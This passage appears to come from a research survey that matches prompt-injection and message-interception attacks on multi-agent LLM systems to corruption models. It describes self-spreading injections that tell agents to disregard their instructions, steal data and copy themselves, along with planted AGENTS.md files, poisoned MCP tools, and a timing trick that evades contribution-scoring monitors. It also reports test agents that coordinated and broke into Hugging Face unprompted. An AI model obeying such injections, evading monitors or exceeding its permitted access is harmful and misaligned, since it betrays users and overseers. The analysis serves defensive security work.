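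Both insiders know the communication network. Liang and co-workers reconstructed networks from a system's answers, as the previous section described, but did so before the attack began. Knowing the network matters to an insider too. In the gathering game, the insider did the most damage when it could write to all three honest agents, and less when it could write to two. It had no effect when it was at the end of a chain, or at a leaf of a star with a stubborn agent at the centre, and could write to only one.

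### Scoring each agent's contribution

Defenders, like attackers, can read the messages to find influential agents. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score how much each agent contributed to the final answer and look for outliers.

1. A separate language model marks every message +1 if the recipient's next reply agrees with it, −1 if the reply contradicts it, and 0 if it made little difference.
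2. In the last round, each agent scores +1 if its answer matches the group's and −1 if it does not.
3. The method works backwards through the rounds. An agent's score in one round is the average, over the recipients of its message, of the mark multiplied by the recipient's score in the next round.
4. It averages each agent's scores over all rounds. If an agent differs from the others by 1.5 or more on average, the system deletes its messages.

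In a group of five GPT-4o agents, an attacker that argues for wrong answers reduced accuracy on exam questions from 88.4% to 76.3%. The scoring method restored accuracy to 85.4%, and the best rival defence, a trained classifier, restored it to 83.7%. The scoring method identified the malicious agents more than 90% of the time across five kinds of attack. The classifier's detection rate fell to between 81% and 83% on one of these attacks, in which the attacker imitates other agents' messages with slight changes of meaning.

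Averaging over rounds favours an attacker who waits. Suppose that in a four-round discussion everyone else agrees on the right answer until the last round, when the attacker persuades them to switch to a wrong one, and that the marks are accurate. If the attacker argued for the wrong answer from round 1, its average score is 1 and everyone else's is −0.5, so the difference is exactly 1.5 and the method catches it. If the attacker was honest until it began arguing for the wrong answer in round 3, its average is 0 and the difference is only 0.5, so the method misses it even though the group ends up with the same wrong answer.

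Checking each round separately would expose the late attacker, because in round 3 it scores +1 while all the others score −1. But an honest agent that notices a mistake in round 3 and convinces the others would produce the same pattern, since the scores measure influence but not whether it was good.

Wu and colleagues also report tests in which the network and the attacker's identity change over time. Rival defences lost about 3% on average, while their own did as well as it had on a fixed network. A changing attacker is adaptive in the proofs' sense only if it picks the next agent based on what it has read, rather than on a fixed schedule.

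### What could change during each run

| Attack | Victims | Timing | Content | Can it rewrite a sent message? | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-in-the-Middle | One, fixed | Whenever the victim receives messages | Adapts each time | Yes, but only messages to the victim | Static |
| MAST | A new recipient possible in each round | The attacker may skip rounds | Adapts, within similarity limits | Yes, on connections it controls | Closest to strongly adaptive, without a limit on victims |
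| Inverted reports | Random, then fixed | Every turn of the chosen agents | Fixed rule | Yes, before the next agent reads it | Random faults |
| Insider of Sun and co-workers | One, fixed | Every round | The announced position adapts; the text is a template | No | Static |
| Insider of Ju and co-workers | One, fixed | Every round | Adapts | No | Static |
| Attacks on contribution scoring, main tests | Fixed | During the discussion | Varies with the attack | No | Static |

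Only MAST chooses new victims in response to messages, and its main results do not compare this with attacking the best fixed victim under the same budget.

The network with random links in the Agent-in-the-Middle study would be a good place to measure how much an attacker gains by choosing its victim. The system redraws the links and the speaking order before each question, but the attacker always intercepts the second agent. The study lacks a test in which the attacker picks its one victim after the draw.

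The complete network gives a rough estimate of how much an attacker could gain by waiting to choose its victim. Suppose the speaking order were random, and intercepting the first speaker worked as often as intercepting the second. An attacker who had to choose its victim before the order was drawn would succeed about 61% of the time. One who could see the order and then intercept the last speaker would succeed about 95% of the time. About 20 questions per attacker would usually be enough to detect a gap that large, but detecting a gap of ten percentage points would take about 350.

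## What prompt-injection attackers have been able to see and control

In the interception experiments, attackers could read and rewrite messages because the researchers had given them access to the connections. An outsider usually controls only a web page, an email or a tool that some agent will read. The corruption model that fits such an attacker depends on what it can read while the agents work, when it chooses a victim, and how often its text takes control of an agent. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from researchers' demonstrations, and some comes from surveys of the web and a few disclosed attacks.

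### Text planted on web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then separated real injections from articles about the subject, partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. Two other databases brought the total to 15,387.

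Few of these injections are attempts at theft. Site operators wrote four fifths of the Common Crawl cases, often to annoy or repel programs that copy their pages. The most common injection tells the model reading it to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. About 4,100 are meant to keep personal details or copyrighted text out of AI systems, and about 3,100 are meant to expose bots. Only 13 request secrets or hidden prompts.

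Whoever writes such a page targets a kind of victim, such as a crawler, a search assistant or a program that screens job applications, rather than an individual agent. They also choose the target long before the run. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had stored a year earlier, 66% already carried an injection. The writer normally cannot see what an agent does with the text. The exceptions are 598 traps that try to make an agent reveal itself, for example by contacting a certain address.

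Models rarely followed these injections. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats. Models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text, which doesn't show that a passage was hidden from human readers. Small models reached 8% on plain text. The overall rate was 1.1% for the page's HTML code and 0.2% for the complete server response, partly because 20% of the HTML runs and 26% of the server-response runs failed, mostly on pages too long for the model. An attacker who wants an agent to act, rather than just write a strange summary, faces further obstacles.

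Google searched several editions of the same archive and found mostly pranks, advertising and attempts to deter AI readers. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google saw little use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text that tries to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks.

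Archive searches would miss a more capable attacker who chooses victims as they arrive. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a site can show an injection only to particular AI agents and serve an ordinary page to everyone else, including the archive's crawler.

### Attacks and demonstrations on particular agents

TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes an attack that the security company Forever Security found on a customer's computer. The Downloads folder contained a file named AGENTS.md, a name that coding agents treat as marking standing instructions. The file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens, which give access to logged-in accounts. The company says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage. It could not determine how the file got there, but suspects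 that a compromised website placed it through the browser. The researchers then reproduced the attack as a demonstration on two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

That attacker did not need to read anything in advance, and the victim was whoever started an agent in that folder. A successful attack could have let the attacker read a great deal. The article advises users to check that their agent's settings do not send its requests to an unfamiliar address. Whoever controls that address could read everything the agent sends to its model and write the replies. That would be active corruption as the proofs define it, and the injection would only be the means of gaining that control.

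An attacker can learn from a defence's warnings, as researchers at Salt Labs showed with Manus, an agent that can read its owner's email. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that they first sent an email with a hidden instruction, which Manus detected and told the owner about. From the wording of the warning, the researchers worked out that Manus had begun to follow the instruction before a safety mechanism stopped it. They tried other encodings until a harmless test program ran before the warning appeared. Manus has since fixed the flaw. The researchers could read the warnings because they were testing the service themselves. A real attacker would not see a stranger's warnings, but could open an account and practise there.

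Tool providers can see and control more than people who write web pages or emails. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, programs that offer functions to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The operator of a server receives each call an agent makes and writes each reply, so the operator can decide during the run which agent to attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports a study by Ox Security of 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Of the MCP servers that Ox Security flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injections or poisoned tool descriptions. Publishers ran 67% of the servers on their own machines, where nobody else can check the code. However, 82% were malicious from the first version observed, so most of these publishers had prepared the attack before they knew who would use the tool.

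*ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack that watches the agent's progress during a run and sends a corrective hint through a tool whenever the agent skips or repeats a step. It reached success rates of up to 96.7% without defences. The attacker in this scenario is also the user who writes the agent's task, which makes the attack much easier than it would be for an outside tool provider. The attack adapts during the run but keeps the same victim.

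Many other disclosures are demonstrations. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counts four research teams that broke agents in four ways within ten days of July 2026, one of them by poisoning an agent's memory. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes Tenet Security's method for making coding agents run an attacker's program. In the attacks on the web and in the Downloads folder, the planted text addressed whichever agent read it. The evidence that one agent can pass an injection to another comes from researchers' tests.

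### Attackers who learn from failed attempts

The largest public record of people trying to write injections comes from the competition described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). In it, 839 participants emailed a simulated assistant to try to make it send an unauthorised email. The organisers chose email because such injections work on real applications, and they cite Microsoft's vulnerability notice for M365 Copilot, CVE-2025-32711, as an example.

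Participants knew how the assistant retrieved emails, which defence it used and what counted as success. They did not know the system prompt or the exact name of the email tool, and could not see the assistant's reply. After each attempt they learned which stages had worked, such as getting past the detector or triggering the tool, and they faced no penalty for failing. An attacker emailing a stranger would get less feedback. The participants were adaptive attackers in the prompt-injection literature's sense, but the assistant was their only target.

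In the first phase, fewer than 1% of about 371,000 submissions succeeded from start to finish. Emails that evaded the detectors were less likely to control the model. The assistant called the tool for 4% of them, compared with 19% of the emails that a detector caught.

The next table shows how success depended on the defence. The team figures are for GPT-4o-mini in the setting where the unauthorised email also had to reveal a number from another email. The attempt counts are averages over all settings and include only teams that eventually succeeded.

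| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Failed attempts before the first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| TaskTracker, which looks for a change of task in the model's activations | 44% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 |
| All defences together | 17% | not reported |

Results varied widely around these averages, and a few teams needed thousands of attempts. In the second phase, which had stronger defences, nobody defeated GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were active. An attacker has to practise before the election, and the competition's later tests suggest that this preparation carries over to other models. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed collected emails on models that had not been part of the challenge. GPT-4o made unauthorised tool calls in 58% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 47% and GPT-5 in 23%. This test was looser than the competition's, which also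 required the right recipient and content and an undetected email.

*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of learning. The attacker controls one source that the agent reads, such as an email, and observes only the agent's outward behaviour. It cannot see the system prompt, the user's request or the model's internals. After each run, a set of rules labels the outcome as success, partial success, detected or ignored, and a language model rewrites the injection in response. On the AgentDojo benchmark, this raised the success rate from 12–33% to 18–48%, depending on the model.

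Feedback helped most when the attacker already had a good disguise. On another benchmark, Chen and colleagues tried to make Qwen3.5-27B take harmful actions. A plain injection never worked. Rewriting it after failures raised the success rate to 18%, and starting from a collection of known disguises raised it to 24%. Doing both raised it to 67%, with an average of 2.5 rewrites. On AgentDojo, a defence that restricts the tools an agent can use held all the attacks to a 0.4% success rate.

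An attacker who sees only outward behaviour learns only between runs. Chen and colleagues' attacker also sees every action the agent takes, but a supplier who sends a PDF to the company with the invoices might see only whether the money arrives. The supplier would not see the ten agents' discussion or the signer's name, and would be adaptive only if something outside the company revealed these in time to act on them.

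Knowledge of the victim's circumstances can matter more than repeated attempts. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The claim of approval contains no suspicious command, and the agent should pay if it is true. An automated attack that forged details such as who was asking and on what authority succeeded against an email assistant in 96.7% of cases, compared with under 1% for fixed injections. An attacker who could read the agents' messages would know which approval to forge, so reading them may make corruption more likely even when it does not change which agent the attacker targets.

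### Corruption as a chance event

In the proofs, the adversary can corrupt any party it chooses until it has used up its budget t. A prompt-injection attacker's attempt to corrupt a party may fail, though the attacker may try again. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5. The table compares them with the figures expected if attempts were independent.

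| Attempts | Reported success | If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

Repeated attempts help the attacker a great deal, but less than they would if the attempts were independent, presumably because some situations are much harder to exploit than others. The probability that an agent is compromised therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and on what the agent is doing at the time.

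*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) measured these chances in a group of six agents that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator directed agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The attacker controlled some of the content the agents read, but none of the agents. Paul and Nandy tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each, and counted a success when an agent acted outside its permitted role.

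| Route of the injection | Success rate |
|---|---|
| User's input | 19% |
| Results from tools, such as a poisoned document | 43% |
| Messages from one agent to another | 31% |
| Cascades that misdirect the orchestrator | 28% |

These rates are probably high for current systems, because the models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) date from 2024 and Paul and Nandy report the highest rate among the three for each attack. But an attacker who kept refining the texts might do better. The description of the attacks between agents suggests that the 31% rate was measured starting from an agent that already carried the injection. If so, and if the steps are independent, an outsider who has to get a document past one agent and then reach another would succeed about 13% of the time.

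Suppose a protocol with ten agents tolerates three corruptions, and one agent is already corrupted and writes once to each of the other nine. If each message independently has a 31% chance of corrupting its recipient, more than three agents end up corrupted in 56% of runs. At 10%, this happens in about 5% of runs, and at 2.8%, in about 0.2%.

Paul and Nandy report the 2.8% after adding signed messages and a record of who contributed to each. It is hard to see why signatures would help so much, since a corrupted agent can sign its own messages. Perhaps the record of contributors accounted for most of the improvement, or the test messages did not come from the agents named as their senders.

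A theorem with a budget still says something when the number of corruptions, K, is random. Suppose no adversary limited to t corruptions can cause some bad event, such as a wrong payment, with probability above e. Imagine a second attacker that behaves exactly like the real one but stops just before its corruption number t + 1. The two cause the same events in every run where K is at most t, so

Pr[bad event] ≤ e + Pr[K > t]

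Longer keys can make e tiny, but they don't reduce the second term. In the example with ten agents, that term alone is 56%, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about the system. A designer has to lower this term by exposing fewer agents to outside text, limiting who can write to whom, or making each agent harder to corrupt.

The formula also shows when a static proof is enough. If every agent reads the same PDF before the run, and whether an agent obeys depends only on its own random choices, we can treat those choices as made in advance. That fixes the set of corrupted agents before the run, so e can come from a static proof. If the infection spreads through messages whose recipients depend on the run, for example because every agent writes to the elected signer, the set of corrupted agents depends on the election. Then e has to come from an adaptive proof, even though the attacker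 made no decision after sending the PDF.

### Instructions that choose the next victim

An attacker who cannot see the run can write instructions for an agent that can. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, introduced this for groups of agents. An earlier attack, Morris II, had spread copies of a prompt between email assistants. The text in *Prompt Infection* also gives each infected agent a task that suits its role. It has four parts:

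- an order to disregard the agent's original instructions
- tasks for different roles, so that a database agent collects records and a coding agent writes the program that sends them out
- a shared note in which the agents pass the collected data along
- an order to copy the whole text into the next message

In some versions, the last agent leaves out the copy so that the user never sees the injection.

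Lee and Tiwari tested prompt injections on chains of agents that used GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, an injection that did not copy itself rarely got beyond two agents. A self-copying injection got further, although it succeeded about 20% less often than when all agents saw everything. In larger groups that shared all messages, the non-copying injection was better at stealing data, possibly because self-copying required the agents to reproduce a long text as well as cooperate.

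They also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that met in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The infection reached everyone in about 5 turns with 10 agents and about 11 turns with 50. The minimum is 4 turns for 10 agents and 6 for 50, because the number of infected agents can at most double each turn when they meet in pairs. The text spread this fast because it also caused the agents' memory system to rate it as important. Without that manipulation, the infection died out.

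The injected text contains a strategy, because what each agent does depends on what it finds when the text arrives. An adaptive adversary in a proof is also an algorithm that exists before the run, and it is adaptive because its choice of victims depends on what it sees. An infected agent can make those observations for the attacker. If the text instructs agents to forward it to whichever agent wins an election, an infected agent reads the announcement and sends the text to the winner, with no further action by the attacker.

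Suppose the company's document reader receives a poisoned PDF, and the lottery picks a signer from the other nine agents and announces the name. For illustration, suppose also that the PDF corrupts the reader 48% of the time and that a message from the corrupted reader corrupts the signer 36% of the time, the rates Paul and Nandy found for poisoned documents and for poisoned responses between agents. If the injected text names one agent in advance, that agent is the signer in one run out of nine, so the attack succeeds in about 2% of runs, compared with about 17% if the text says "the signer" instead.

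A text that tells the reader to write to all nine agents also has a 17% chance of corrupting the signer. It works without knowledge of the election, but it sends eight more messages that somebody might notice. Choosing the victim late therefore makes the attack harder to notice but no more likely to succeed, unless the message has to fit the victim or the agents can send only a few messages.

In Lee and Tiwari's chains, the system's design determines who reads the next message, and in their towns, random meetings do, so they did not test a text that chooses its victim. Later work has done more to extend how infections spread than to let them choose their victims. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrates a self-copying attack on OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, in which the infection persists and passes through several agents in turn. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) demonstrates an infection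 that spreads across different frameworks, without any action by a user, through files that agents store and load again later. An agent may therefore reload the infection when it starts a new task. Where the framework places the file in the agent's context determines whether the attack works.

Self-spreading text is weaker than an adaptive adversary in some ways. It can use only what infected agents can read, each step may fail, and an agent may copy the text incompletely. It is stronger in another way, because its spread isn't limited to t agents.

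Secret self-selection would hide the signer from the infected reader, as it hides a blockchain leader from an attacker. It would not help if the injected text had already infected the agent that wins the lottery, because that agent would have access to the result. The protection depends on how many agents are infected when the draw happens.

### One cause, many corrupted agents

A budget also fails when one cause affects many agents at once, even if the attacker is not adaptive. The web survey suggests this could be common, since 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. The same sentence appears on many pages, and agents built on the same model are likely to react to it in similar ways.

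Suppose ten agents read the same document and each has a 10% chance of obeying an instruction in it. As the first section showed, the chance of exceeding a budget of three is 1.3% if the agents obey independently and 10% if they all obey together. A case between these two can be worse than both. If the wording works on this model in 20% of cases, and each agent then obeys independently with probability 50% and never otherwise, each agent's average is still 10%, but more than three obey in about 17% of runs. One agent's average is therefore not enough to estimate how often the budget will be exceeded, and a tester has to give the same document to the whole group and count how many agents obey in each run.

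Mixing models from several companies should reduce the problem but not remove it. Participants in the email competition wrote their attacks against Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini, but many of the attacks also worked on other models. One of these models was trained specifically to resist injection, and it made unauthorised calls in 32% of the replays.

A shared cause need not involve an attacker. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* recounts how roughly 700 OpenAI agents, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, turned an internal software registry into a message board, coordinated through it and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Nobody had ordered the attack, but the agents shared a developer and a test, and they were trying to succeed at their assigned tasks. All of them would count towards t, even though nobody had to choose them one by one.

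### Which corruption model fits which attacker

The table lists the closest model for each kind of attacker. In all rows except the last two, the attacker may fail to corrupt an agent it has chosen.

| Attacker | What it sees during the run | When it fixes its victims | Evidence | Closest corruption model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a public web page | Usually nothing | Before the run, by type of agent | Attacks in the field | Static, with a low chance of control |
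| Author of a planted instruction file | Nothing until an agent obeys | Before the run: whoever opens the folder | One disclosed attack, later reproduced | Static |
| Email sender who practises beforehand | Nothing in the real run | Before the run | LLMail-Inject and the Manus demonstration | Static, with a defence-aware attack |
| Attacker who watches outward behaviour | The agent's actions, used to improve the next attempt | Before the first attempt | IterInject, on benchmarks | Static, with a refined attack |
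| Operator of a tool that agents call | The calls to that tool | Possibly at each call | Suspicious servers in the field; attacks during a run only in demonstrations | Adaptive, among the agents that use the tool |
| Self-spreading text with instructions by role | Whatever the infected agents can read | During the run, if the text says how to choose | Spread demonstrated; choice of victim untested | Adaptive, with no limit on corruptions |
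| Attacker who controls connections between agents | The messages on those connections | In any round | Interception experiments | Closest to strongly adaptive |
| One document or model flaw that affects most agents | Nothing | Before the run | Calculations, and the OpenAI incident without an attacker | None, because corruptions exceed t |
| Attacker who controls the address to which an agent sends its model requests | Everything that agent reads and writes | When the agent's settings change | A warning to users after the attack through the planted file | Full active corruption of that agent |
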